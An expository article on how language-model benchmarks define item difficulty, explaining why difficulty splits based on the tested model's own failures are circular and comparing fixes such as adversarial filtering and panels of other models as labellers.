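# Defining test difficulty with models other than the one being tested

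## How a test item comes to be called hard, and what goes wrong when the tested model decides

Easy-to-hard generalization is how well a machine-learning model performs on hard problems when its training, or the worked examples in its prompt, contained only easy ones. Researchers study it mostly in large language models. They typically divide a collection of test questions (items) into an easy group and a hard group, which is called the difficulty split. They then train a model, the evaluated model, on the easy group and report how well it does on the hard one.

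Researchers are interested in difficulty because training a model to answer correctly usually takes correct answers, which people cannot always supply. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that in sufficiently specific areas of physics, even PhD holders and PhD students get up to 40 percent of objective questions wrong. The paper treats this as a case of scalable oversight, the problem of giving a model a good training signal when nobody can easily tell whether its outputs are right. If a model that learned from easy, cleanly labelled problems also solves hard ones, developers can do without most of the labels for hard problems. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) develops the same idea into an analogy for supervising systems more capable than people, in which humans supervise a model only on easy tasks and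 researchers then test it on hard ones.

Studies disagree about how much the difficulty of training data matters. Hase and colleagues found that easy training data worked nearly as well as hard data. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) lists other work in which hard data did better, and criticizes several earlier studies for splitting their items too coarsely. Settling the disagreement requires a rule for deciding which items are hard.

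### Difficulty relative to a population of solvers

Hase and colleagues point out that a problem can be hard because it requires specialist training, takes people a long time, leaves them unsure of their answer, divides experts who still agree that a right answer exists, or can be solved only by a slow and costly method. All of these describe the people working on the problem as much as the problem itself.

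Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, sorted the many existing measures of difficulty into three groups. Some are based on the problem, for instance on how many elements a solver must keep in mind at once. Others are based on how sparse the good solutions are among the candidates in the search space. The rest are based on how many solvers in a population succeed. Psychometrics, the science of mental testing, generally uses this last kind. It calculates an item's difficulty from earlier results on the same population, without any theory of what makes the item demanding. Hernández-Orallo also warned against applying human difficulty to machines, since many tasks that people find very hard are very easy for machines, and vice versa.

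*When AI Difficulty is Easy*, by Martínez-Plumed, Castellano and colleagues (AAAI artificial intelligence conference, 2022), gives a formal way to judge difficulty scores. Given two random items and a random solver from a population M, the solver should do better on the item with the lower difficulty score. The best difficulty score is the one for which this holds most often. The paper calls the choice of M "key". Difficulty is always relative to M, so the score is human-centred if M consists of people and AI-centred if it consists of AI systems.

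The simplest score of this kind is an error rate. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, write it for a problem p and a reference population M of language models as

D(p) = (number of models in M that answer p wrongly) ÷ (number of models in M).

They stress that the value depends on M, and they measured how much. Their M had eight models from several developers. They split it into two groups of four, ranked the same problems by difficulty for each group, and compared the rankings using a correlation that equals 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.849 on E2H-AMC, a set of competition mathematics problems, but only 0.519 on HARP, another mathematics set. Some of that shortfall must come from coarse scores, because four models can give an item only five different error rates. Even so, many of the HARP problems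 that were hard for one group were not hard for the other. Agreement with human difficulty labels was lower on both sets, at 0.535 on E2H-AMC and 0.354 on HARP.

Many studies replace the raw error rate with item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers together, from nothing more than a table of right and wrong answers. In the one-parameter version, also known as the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is

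P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))),

where θ is the solver's ability and b the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. A solver whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50 percent chance. One unit of extra ability raises the chance to 73 percent, and one unit less lowers it to 27 percent. Larger versions add a parameter for how sharply an item separates strong solvers from weak ones, and another for lucky guesses.

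Martínez-Plumed and colleagues prefer IRT to the plain error rate, partly because a system that fails easy items and solves some hard ones can make the error rate unstable. But when every solver has answered every item, the one-parameter version of IRT, the Rasch model, ranks the items exactly as the error rate does, so a difficulty split puts the same items in the hard group. This is because, at the best fit, the number of correct answers the formula predicts for an item equals the number the solvers gave. The predicted number falls as b rises, so an item with fewer correct answers always gets a higher b. The formula also has no term for an item that is hard for one model and easy for another of equal ability. Failures of that sort still count as wrong answers and raise b.

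### Circularity

If the population M contains only the evaluated model, D(p) is 1 for every item the model failed and 0 for every item it solved. If the failed items form the hard group, the model's accuracy is zero on that group and 100 percent on the easy group. This would happen on any set of questions, with any model that fails at least one item and solves at least one. This fault is called circularity, and it arises when a difficulty split depends on the evaluated model's own failures.

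Published tests contain milder forms of this problem. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark of the same name, made up of 2,500 expert-written questions. They tried every proposed question on several leading models of the time and sent only those the models failed to human reviewers. More than 70,000 logged attempts left about 13,000 questions. GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models used in the filter, scored 2.7 and 8.0 percent on the finished exam. Phan and colleagues state that the low scores are "partially by design", and that they are above zero because a model's answers vary, so it gets some questions right on a later try. The filter suited their aim of making a test that the models of the day could not pass. However, it makes the 2.7 percent poor evidence of how GPT-4o copes with difficult questions in general, because the filter would have pushed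 the score towards zero whatever the questions were like.

The term has a history in neuroscience. In 2009 Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, criticised what they called double dipping, which is using the same data both to select what to analyse and to analyse it. They used all the data from a brain-scan experiment to pick out the points that responded to its conditions, then tested whether a classifier could tell from those points which task a person was doing and what kind of object the person saw. It was right more than 90 percent of the time on both, and did equally well when they put random numbers through the same procedure. When they selected the points independently, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy fell to chance for the task and to about 75 percent for the kind of object. The circular analysis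 had produced a false effect for the task and exaggerated a real one for the kind of object, and the two could not be told apart from the inflated results alone.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) gives an example that closely resembles splitting test items by difficulty. Researchers group neurons by their activity before a treatment, then find that the quiet neurons became more active and the busy ones less active. Noise alone produces the same pattern, because a neuron that happened to be quiet at the first measurement will tend to be closer to average at the second (regression to the mean). In the same way, a model will tend to do better on a second attempt at items it happened to fail on the first.

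A difficulty split made from several models' results can still be circular if the study then reports on those models. *V-REX* (2025), a benchmark for multi-step visual reasoning, sorts its samples into easy, moderate and hard by the results of six model families and then examines the same families' failures. The paper acknowledges that more shared failure on the hard samples is "expected given our stratification", and instead emphasizes that the shared failures cluster at particular steps. This emphasis is sensible but only partly avoids the circularity. The rule for "hard" already targets steps that nearly every family fails, so the scarcity of such steps among the moderate samples also follows from the rule.

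### Four sources of failure

To see how much of a hard group's hardness is circular, it helps to break up the reasons for failure. Let z stand for the tendency of one model to fail one item in one run, relative to that model's average. A simple additive model is

z = g + f + u + e.

Here g is the difficulty that all models share, and f is weakness shared within a model family, meaning models from the same developer with the same base model or training lineage, such as Llama or Qwen. The term u is specific to the individual model, and e is the noise of a single run.

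There is evidence that the terms beyond g are real. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) compares two ways of predicting held-out answers from 100 models. One used overall effects for models, items and answer types. The other added a term for how particular models interact with particular items, which lowered the prediction error (log loss) from 0.3538 to 0.3320. This improvement of about 6 percent is small but consistent, with a gain in each of ten overlapping splits of the data. The interaction term covers f and u together. For f specifically, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) warns that a test filtered with one model can be unfairly hard for another model built on the same pretrained base.

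Noise is also substantial. *Measured or Real?* (2026) presents the same items to 15 models under 32 prompt configurations that varied the wording, the order of the answer options and the number of examples. Reliability means the share of the variation in item scores that would repeat on another measurement. Under a single configuration, it was at most 0.65 for every model. When scores were averaged over all 32, it was at least 0.85 for every model that performed above chance. These figures include the effect of changing the prompt, so they describe something broader than e, but they are still relevant because most studies that label items from one run also use one prompt.

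The term g includes both the real demands of an item, such as a long chain of reasoning or a rarely mentioned fact, and any weaknesses that all language models share. For example, language models process text in chunks that often span several letters, so they might all fail a spelling question that any literate adult could answer. Nobody can separate these two parts of g using only the answers of language models.

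Faulty items end up in g too. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. They judged 668 correct as they stood, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average after the revision, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items whose question or reference answer had been wrong. A wrong answer key marks correct answers as failures for every model, so a filter that keeps the items models fail will tend to keep faulty ones. Zhai and colleagues used model answers as one of their checks, which could have biased the repairs towards what models already say and inflated the gain, though human experts made the final decisions.

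### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that across items the four terms are independent and normally distributed, with variance 0.4 for g and 0.2 each for f, u and e, so z has variance 1. An item's label score is the z of the model that supplies the labels, or the average z if several models supply them. The hard group is the 30 percent of items with the highest label scores. In a normal distribution with variance 1, the mean of the top 30 percent is 1.159.

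How hard the hard group is for the evaluated model depends on what the model's failures have in common with the labels. For normal distributions, the model's mean z on the hard group equals 1.159 times the covariance between its z and the label score, divided by the standard deviation of the label score.

If the labels and the results come from the same run, they are identical and the mean is 1.159. If the evaluated model labels the items in one run and takes the test in another, the noise differs and the runs share only g, f and u. Their variances sum to 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8, so the mean is 0.8 × 1.159 = 0.927. If another model from the same family labels the items, it shares g and f with the evaluated model, and the mean is 0.6 × 1.159 = 0.695. An unrelated model shares only g, which gives 0.4 × 1.159 = 0.464.

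With ten models from ten other families, the average label score keeps all of g. The other three terms partly cancel, so their combined variance falls from 0.6 to 0.6 ÷ 10 = 0.06. The label score then has variance 0.46 and standard deviation 0.678, and the result is (0.4 ÷ 0.678) × 1.159 = 0.684. The table shows the sources of each total and adds a case with ten siblings. Small mismatches in the sums come from rounding.

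| Source of the labels | from g | from f | from u | from e | Mean z of the evaluated model on the hard group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluated model, same run | 0.464 | 0.232 | 0.232 | 0.232 | 1.159 |
| The evaluated model, earlier run | 0.464 | 0.232 | 0.232 | 0 | 0.927 |
| One sibling model | 0.464 | 0.232 | 0 | 0 | 0.695 |
| Ten sibling models | 0.579 | 0.290 | 0 | 0 | 0.869 |
| One unrelated model | 0.464 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.464 |
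| Ten models from ten other families | 0.684 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.684 |

Residual dependence is the part of the hard group's measured hardness that comes from the weaknesses of the evaluated model or its family, which is the sum of the f and u columns. With labels from an earlier run of the evaluated model, it is 0.464 out of 0.927, or half. With sibling labels it is a third, even with ten siblings, because averaging over siblings cancels the weaknesses peculiar to each and keeps the ones they share. With labels from other families it is zero. This assumes that different families have independent weaknesses, which isn't guaranteed because developers may train on much the same text.

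The totals in the last column are nearly equal for the hard group chosen by one sibling (a mean of 0.695) and the one chosen by ten unrelated models (0.684). Judged only by the evaluated model's accuracy, the two splits would look equally good, but a third of the hardness in the sibling's group is specific to the family it shares with the evaluated model. Without drawing on the evaluated model, the ten unrelated models also do better than a single one, which reaches only 0.464. Adding more families would help only a little, since even an unlimited number would raise the mean to no more than 0.733.

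The second row of the table also differs from the neuroscience case. For Kriegeskorte and colleagues, independent data fix the problem, because whatever survives in fresh measurements is a fact about the brains under study. A weakness u that recurs in every run is likewise a fact about the evaluated model, but a study of easy-to-hard generalization needs a hard group that is hard because of the items themselves.

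The errors in such a study can run in opposite directions. Suppose researchers use one run of a model to label the items as easy or hard, train that model on the easy ones, and test it again on the hard ones. Even if the training taught it nothing, its mean z on the hard group drops from 1.159 to 0.927 because the noise is new, and the drop looks like successful generalization. If they then compare this 0.927 with the model's results on easy items, the wide gap may lead them to conclude that skills from easy problems do not carry over to hard ones, even though half of the hardness reflects weaknesses that this model or its family already had. Testing the untrained model a second time would expose the first error but not the second.

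The invented variances will be closer to real ones on some tests than on others. *Measured or Real?* suggests that 0.2 is too low for the noise in a single prompt configuration. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) breaks down the variance in repeated runs of reasoning tasks. In its comparison of models, it can explain 73.3 percent of the variance, mostly through item difficulty and the interactions of models with items and with whole benchmarks. Repeat effects account for only 0.6 percent, but they appear to be shifts of a whole run up or down, so e may be larger. Noise that affects some items and not others would more naturally fall into the 26.7 percent that remains unexplained.

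### Three kinds of fix

Makin and Orban de Xivry advise researchers to form groups using one part of the data and test them on another, splitting the data by participants or by trials. Both options have counterparts for language models, and a third option requires no answers from models.

Researchers can set the difficulty labels using a reference panel of other models. This removes the effects specific to the evaluated model (u) and the chance variation in its answers (e). It also removes the effects shared with related models (f) if none of them are on the panel. Researchers can also use cross-fitting, in which some of the evaluated model's repeated answers set the labels and the rest supply the results. This removes e but leaves f and u. A third option is to split the items by a model-free feature, which is a property fixed before any model runs, such as the number of steps in the written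 solution. This keeps every model's failures out of the labels, but it works only to the extent that the property makes items harder.

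## Filtering a test with the tested model or with a different one: eighteen models compared

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examines how much the choice of labelling model matters. Phang, Chen and colleagues used each of 18 language models to pick out the hard items in a test, then gave every resulting version to all 18. The models are tiny by today's standards, at 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but the results show how a model fares when its own base model did the filtering and when another one did.

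### The AFLite filter

The filter is a version of AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering). *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) studied the algorithm in detail as a way to clean datasets. People who write test items often leave accidental clues to the right answer, and a model can score well by learning the clues instead of the task. AFLite removes items whose answers a simple classifier can reliably predict.

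Le Bras and colleagues reported that model accuracy on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 92 to 62 percent after filtering, while human performance stayed high. But the filter used representations of the data from the model RoBERTa-large, and the models they trained on the data were also built on RoBERTa-large. The drop alone therefore doesn't show how much of the remaining items' difficulty was specific to RoBERTa-large.

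Phang and colleagues adapted the algorithm so that it filters test items without ever training on them. It works as follows.

1. Take a pretrained model and fine-tune it (train it further) on a small part of the task's training data. This was 10 percent for two of the datasets and 5,000 items for the other two. The partly tuned model then turns every training and test item into a representation, which is a list of numbers.
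2. Draw 64 random subsets of the training items and train a weak classifier on each. The classifiers see only the representations.
3. Let all 64 classifiers predict the answer to each test item. The share of correct predictions is the item's predictability score.
4. Remove every test item with a score of 0.75 or more. Also remove the most predictable training items, up to a fixed quota.
5. Repeat with what is left, until too few training items reach 0.75 to fill the quota. The surviving test items are the hard set.

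The first round usually removed more than half of the test items. The remaining items are those whose answers the classifiers could not easily predict from the filtering model's representations, not simply those the model fails. An item that 70 percent of the classifiers got right would still remain. This makes the filter less directly circular than one that keeps the items a model answers incorrectly.

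### What happened to scores and rankings

Phang and colleagues filtered four datasets. SNLI and MNLI are tests of natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. To get the models they would test, they separately fine-tuned each of the 18 models three times on the full training data. They ran each filter with three random seeds and averaged the results.

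On the full MNLI set, 16 of the 18 models scored between 81 and 91 percent. After filtering with the large version of DeBERTa v3, the strongest model, none scored above 45 percent, compared with about 33 percent for guessing. Stronger filters generally lowered all models' scores on all four datasets. The effect was smaller on the two common-sense tests, where most models stayed far above chance. Filtering with one model therefore selects items that are also hard for other models, as expected if much of the difficulty is shared across models.

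Filtering lowered a model's rank more when its own base model did the filtering. Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full set with its rank on the set filtered by its own base. Nearly every model fell, typically by several places, and none rose.

A fall in rank is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because a model near the top has more room to fall than to rise, and small errors can reorder 18 scores once the filter has squeezed them into a range of about ten points. Even an unbiased filter would push many strong models down. However, chance reordering should also have lifted some of the weaker models, and that did not happen. Filters also lowered the accuracy of the model they were based on more, on average, than that of the other models, which is further evidence of bias.

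Rankings also changed from one filter to another when neither shared a base with the models being ranked. On MNLI and SNLI, the strongest filters scrambled the order, while on the common-sense tests the better models still tended to rank higher. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the strongest filters may leave so few solvable examples that the order is mostly noise.

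Later results favour the second reading. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) applies AFLite to TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, using a separate text-embedding model as the filter. The ranking of models stayed close to the original, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.98. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) reports that texts selected for difficulty ranked models better than randomly chosen ones. Neither result involves a filter that shares its base with a tested model, so they are not evidence about the own-base penalty.

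On three of the four datasets, the weakest models did slightly better as the filters got stronger, which suggests that models of similar strength fail in similar ways. Phang and colleagues propose that weak models rely on crude rules of thumb, so a weak filter keeps the items on which those rules fail, while a strong filter solves those items and removes them.

### Where the own-base penalty comes from

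The test-takers were tuned separately from the filters, so a filter's chance errors had no reason to recur in a test-taker. The penalty therefore cannot be due to noise from a single run. It cannot be due to differences in tuning data either, because all 18 filters were tuned on the same samples.

A filter and its own test-taker started from the same pretrained model, which the filter shares with no other test-taker. Of the four sources of failure, the penalty therefore belongs to f, the weakness that related models share. The experiment cannot separate the effect of pretraining from that of the model's size and architecture, which are also identical in these pairs. Phang and colleagues also singled out only pairs with exactly the same pretrained model, so they do not separately estimate how much a filter built on RoBERTa-large penalizes RoBERTa-base, for example.

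Reweighting the items afterwards does not remove the penalty. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, write a model's accuracy as a sum over difficulty levels h:

accuracy = Σ p(h) × A(h),

where p(h) is the share of items at level h and A(h) is the model's accuracy on them. If a filter adds hard items but draws them at random within each level, only p(h) changes. Researchers can then recover the accuracy on the original test by putting the old shares back. A filter that shares the tested model's base does something else. Among items that are equally hard for models in general, it favours those that this base gets wrong, which lowers A(h) itself. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues call such a change unrecoverable unless one knows exactly how the selection worked.

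### Items that people wrote to defeat a model

Test-makers can also ask people to write new items while a model answers them, and keep the ones it gets wrong. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues built ANLI, a language-inference test, this way in three rounds. The writers worked against BERT-Large in the first round and against a set of RoBERTa-large models, trained with different random seeds, in the other two. The system picked one model from the set at random each turn so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single model.

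BERT necessarily scores zero on the first round, which people wrote against it. Williams, Thrush and Kiela, in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), also measured the probability that models gave to the correct label. On the first round, BERT gave it an average probability of between 0.10 and 0.13, depending on the type of item. On the later rounds, which people wrote against a stronger model, the average was between 0.25 and 0.34, close to the one third that guessing would give. The RoBERTa models had low but non-zero accuracy on the rounds written against them, because each item only had to defeat one of them.

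Phang and colleagues then fine-tuned their own 18 models on SNLI and MNLI and tested them on ANLI. On the first round, about half scored at chance and the stronger ones scored well above it. On the second and third rounds, almost all scored at chance except the largest DeBERTa models, which did better, and RoBERTa-large, which scored markedly below chance. Difficulty alone cannot explain a score below chance, because a model that guessed at random would still be right a third of the time. The items must lead RoBERTa-large towards particular wrong answers, even though this copy had a new seed and different training data from the ones the writers had faced. Using several seeds protected ANLI from the quirks of any one training run, but not from weaknesses that every copy of RoBERTa-large shares.

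AdversarialQA, a reading-comprehension test, gives similar but weaker evidence. In *Beat the AI* (2020), Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues collected a separate set of questions against each of three models (BiDAF, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large). Each model scored zero on its own set. When they retrained the models on the same data with a different random seed, the new copies recovered some of the lost performance, so part of the effect was noise. *Beat the AI* suggests using groups of models as opponents in future. Phang and colleagues found that sets written against stronger models were harder for all the models they tested, with signs that each set was harder still for the model it was written against. But only two of the three opponents were among their 18 models, and they drew no firm conclusion.

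### Disagreement about the right answer

A filter from an unrelated base removes the own-base penalty, but it still selects items with doubtful labels. Five people labelled each test item in MNLI and SNLI, and an item was included only if at least three of them agreed. Agreement with the official label averaged 88.5 percent across the full MNLI set, 87.2 percent on the items that survived the weakest filter, and 73.2 percent on those that survived the strongest. Agreement was about 91 percent on items removed in the first round, whichever model did the filtering. SNLI showed the same trend.

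Low agreement can mean that an item is hard enough that careful people get it wrong, that it has more than one defensible answer, or that its label is a mistake. Phang and colleagues could not tell these cases apart. They suggested collecting more human answers for contested items and scoring models on how well they predict the spread of opinion. Ordinary accuracy scoring marks a model wrong on a contested item whenever it gives the minority answer. The problem appears under every filter, so replacing the filter or combining several does not solve it.

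Human review can remove some of these items. *ARCH-B* (2026), a multimodal benchmark paper, tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pixtral Large and GPT-4.1 on 2,200 machine-generated questions. It then manually reviewed the 1,013 questions that at most two of the four models answered correctly. All four had missed 147 of these, and the paper describes such questions as potentially "difficult, ambiguous, or invalid".

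### Filtering with a mixed set of models

Phang and colleagues proposed remedying the own-base penalty by filtering with a varied group of models, so that no single model bears the full effect. They did not try this, and whether it works depends heavily on the rule for combining the models' failures.

Baldini, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Keeping Up with the Language Models*, used three models, ELECTRA, RoBERTa and BART, to filter a language-inference test for social bias. They kept an item if at least one of the three got it wrong. A fourth model, ALBERT, was left out of the filtering. It scored 68.9 percent on the filtered test, down from above 90 on the original, so the difficulty carried over to a model that hadn't been used to select the items. RoBERTa and BART scored between 60 and 69 percent, but ELECTRA scored only 33.8. ELECTRA had also been the weakest model on the original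 test, so the filter is not the only reason for its low score. Still, the items it got wrong made up about two thirds of the final test. When a filter keeps any item that at least one model fails, most of the items it keeps can be ones that the weakest model got wrong.

A more recent test allows the penalty to be measured directly. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, started with 2,665 questions about everyday life in Taiwan and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models failed. They then repeated the selection with one model left out and tested that model on the resulting set. The table compares the scores for six of the seven models. The last column shows how many questions only that model failed, calculated as the size of the published set minus the size of the set chosen without the model.

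| Model | Accuracy on all questions | On the hard set chosen without it | On the published hard set | Questions only it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 83.9% | 75.4% | 74.6% | 17 |
| gemma-4-31B | 73.9% | 61.3% | 59.0% | 63 |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 70.9% | 56.1% | 54.3% | 53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70.1% | 56.3% | 53.1% | 97 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.3% | 54.2% | 51.8% | 74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.2% | 52.9% | 46.9% | 191 |

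Taking part in the selection lowered a model's score by between 0.8 and 6.0 points, with an average of just under 3. The whole difference comes from the questions in the last column, each of which was included because a single model failed it. Together they make up 495 of the 1,696 published questions, or 29 percent. Some of those failures probably happened by chance and would not recur on a second attempt. The comparison also understates the family effect because the pool contains two Gemma models. When one is left out, the other still adds questions that expose their shared weaknesses.

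Huang and colleagues emphasize that the selection preserves the ranking of models. For the seven pool members, the published set must do so. The hard set includes every question that a pool member fails, so the member's total number of failures determines its score on both the hard set and the full set. The versions with one model left out are a better check. In those, the ranking stays the same except that Nemotron and Gemma-3, which were less than a point apart, swap places by 0.2 points.

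Qwen3.8-27B provides the cleanest evidence because it took no part in the selection. It scored 72.0 percent on all the questions and 59.0 percent on the hard set, which implies about 95 percent on the 969 questions that the filter removed. The questions that the filter kept are therefore much harder for an outside model too. Every pool member scores exactly 100 percent on the removed questions, because the filter removed only questions that all seven had solved. Using this division to compare easy and hard performance would exaggerate the gap for pool members by raising their easy scores and lowering their hard ones.

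Other recent benchmarks count an item as hard only if several models do poorly on it. *ArenaBencher* (2025) averages the losses of several sampled models, so one model's quirks have less influence. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of accounting work, started from 599 tasks grouped into simulated workplaces. It kept the workplaces where Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest average scores on each workplace's 16 hardest tasks. Selecting whole workplaces also makes the selection less sensitive to luck on any one task.

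The strictest rule is to keep only items that every model fails. The mathematics platform MathArena, described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), did this for its Apex set of 12 competition problems, which no frontier model it tested in August 2025 could solve. When the test is used on a model outside the group, this rule protects best against the peculiar weaknesses of any one filtering model, because it excludes problems that only one model fails. It is also the most circular rule for the models that did the filtering, since each starts from a score of zero, and the most likely to keep a problem with a wrong answer key.

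## Smaller and older models as judges of difficulty: the 2024 experiments of Hase and colleagues

Letting smaller models set the difficulty labels keeps the evaluated model's failures out of them. In 2024, Hase and colleagues used four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to sort items into easy and hard, then measured how a much larger model did on the hard ones. They wanted to see how well a strong model handles items that weaker models find hard, as a stand-in for a future in which people cannot label the problems they want a model to solve, rather than to prevent circularity in the labels. Small models were also cheaper to run. The study's other six difficulty measures were human ones, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps.

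### Supervision Gap Recovered

Accuracy on hard items does not by itself show what a model gained from easy training data, because a pretrained model can already solve some of them. Hase and colleagues therefore compared three accuracies on the same hard items. "Easy" is the model's accuracy after training on easy items, "Hard" its accuracy after training on hard items, and "Unsupervised" its accuracy with no training examples at all. Their measure is

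Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR) = (Easy − Unsupervised) ÷ (Hard − Unsupervised).

The Supervision Gap Recovered equals 1 if training on easy examples helps as much as training on hard ones, and 0 if it doesn't help. Training here means putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, fitting a linear classifier to the model's internal representations (a linear probe), or fine-tuning the model with QLoRA, a method that uses little memory.

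One of the splits used college-level science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, as the hard items and high-school questions from the same exam as the easy ones. Llama-2-70b, the main model in the study, scored 48.3 percent on the college questions without examples, 53.5 percent with ten high-school examples and 53.6 percent with ten college examples. The SGR is (53.5 − 48.3) ÷ (53.6 − 48.3) = 5.2 ÷ 5.3, or about 0.98. The published estimate is 0.97, and the difference could come from rounding.

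The table gives the SGR for Llama-2-70b, prompted with examples, on four of the human splits. ARC has school science questions, StrategyQA has yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining several facts, and GSM8K has school math word problems.

| Hard items | Number of hard items | SGR with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, grade 8 | 1,588 | 0.96 ± 0.10 |
| MMLU, college level | 603 | 0.97 ± 0.59 |
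| StrategyQA, 4 or 5 reasoning steps | 427 | 0.72 ± 0.93 |
| GSM8K, 6 to 11 reasoning steps | 333 | 0.79 ± 0.60 |

Only the ARC result is precise. The StrategyQA interval runs from −0.21 to 1.65, with a p-value of 0.08, although Hase and colleagues describe their results as statistically significant. The MMLU interval runs from well under half of the gap to more than all of it.

The intervals are wide partly because the ratio divides by a small number. On the college questions, Llama-2-13b scored 38.0 percent without examples, 39.2 with easy ones and 39.6 with hard ones, which gives an SGR of 0.75. If it had answered two or three more of the 603 questions correctly after seeing easy examples, the SGR would have been about 1. Testing on all items instead of only the hard ones narrows the intervals (to ± 0.27 on MMLU, for example), but the result no longer measures performance on hard items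 alone. On GSM8K's easy problems, easy examples worked better than hard ones (68.3 against 62.3 percent), which can hide a disadvantage on the hard problems when the results are combined.

A high SGR also doesn't mean that the easy examples taught the model much. Hase and colleagues tried prompts with trivial questions, such as what colour the sky is when it's sunny. Llama-2-70b scored 52.7 percent on college-level MMLU with these prompts, compared with 48.8 without examples and 53.6 with college examples in the same experiment. That is an SGR of 0.81 from questions with no scientific content. They argue that the model learns more than the answer format, because accuracy still varied with the difficulty of the examples, and in three of four comparisons the best prompt was significantly better than the others. Their explanation is that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has.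 On MMLU, however, examples containing no knowledge of the subject were enough to produce most of the gain.

### Difficulty scores from four small models

The model-based measure is called minimum description length (MDL), a term from information theory. A label that a model predicts with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to transmit, so labels that are harder to predict have longer descriptions. Hase and colleagues calculated the score from average probabilities instead of bits.

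1. Train five separate copies of a small model, on 5, 20, 80, 340 and 900 examples of the task.
2. Record the probability that each copy gives to the correct answer of an item outside its training data, and average the five.
3. Do the same with Falcon-7B, Mistral-7B, Persimmon-8B and Llama-1-7B, and average the four results.
4. Put the cut-offs at the 30th and 70th percentiles. Items with the lowest confidence form the hard group, items with the highest confidence form the easy group, and the rest are medium.

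In symbols, the average confidence on item x is

c(x) = (1/4) Σₘ (1/5) Σₙ pₘ,ₙ(correct answer to x),

where m runs over the four models and n over the five training sizes. An item scores well if models get it right after only a few examples. If a model gives the correct answer probabilities of 0.3, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 as the training set grows, the average is 0.74. If its confidence rises only at the end, as in 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, the average is 0.46, although both items finish at the same level. Averaging over five training sets also reduces the influence of luck in any one of them. And because confidence is continuous, four models can rank items more finely than the five possible error rates would allow.

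The full procedure needs 1,000 spare items, 900 for training and 100 for validation, and only ARC and GSM8K had enough. On MMLU and StrategyQA, the score is the four models' average confidence in the correct answer, without training. ARC has both kinds of score.

### How far the labellers were independent of the tested models

Hase and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama-2, a chat version of the largest, Qwen-72B and Mixtral-8x7B. None of these models labelled any items, so any remaining dependence could come only from family weakness (f). The panel of four labelling models included Llama-1, the predecessor of Llama-2, and Mistral-7B, an earlier model from Mixtral's developer. Qwen-72B was the only tested model with no relative on the panel. The results for the model-based splits come from Llama-2-70b, which had one relative among the four labellers.

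The invented variances from the earlier worked example give a rough estimate of this effect. With four labellers, one of them a relative, the average label score has variance 0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 4 = 0.55 and standard deviation 0.742. Its covariance with the evaluated model is 0.4 + 0.2 ÷ 4 = 0.45. The evaluated model's mean z on the hard group is then (0.45 ÷ 0.742) × 1.159 = 0.703, and one ninth of that comes from family weakness. The example assumes that relatives share all of their family's weaknesses. Llama-1-7B and Llama-2-70b are from different generations and differ tenfold in size, so the real share could be smaller than one ninth.

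Scoring the items again without Llama-1 would help to settle this if there were a baseline for comparison. In the example, dropping the related labeller lowers the mean from 0.703 to 0.599, partly because a panel of three averages out less noise than a panel of four. Dropping one of the unrelated labellers lowers it only to 0.698. Researchers should therefore compare all four possible panels of three. If Llama-2-70b scored clearly higher on the hard group chosen without Llama-1 than on those chosen without Falcon-7B, Mistral-7B or Persimmon-8B, the original labels probably reflected some of the Llama family's weaknesses. If all four panels gave about the same result, the family effect would be small.

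The labellers also differ in quality, so removing Llama-1 might affect the results for reasons unrelated to family. Testing Mixtral on the same four panels would control for this. If the cause is family weakness, removing Llama-1 should affect Llama-2 most, and removing Mistral-7B should affect Mixtral most. The scores without examples could be retabulated from stored answers, but recalculating the SGR would take new runs, because a new split also changes which items count as easy and hard training examples.

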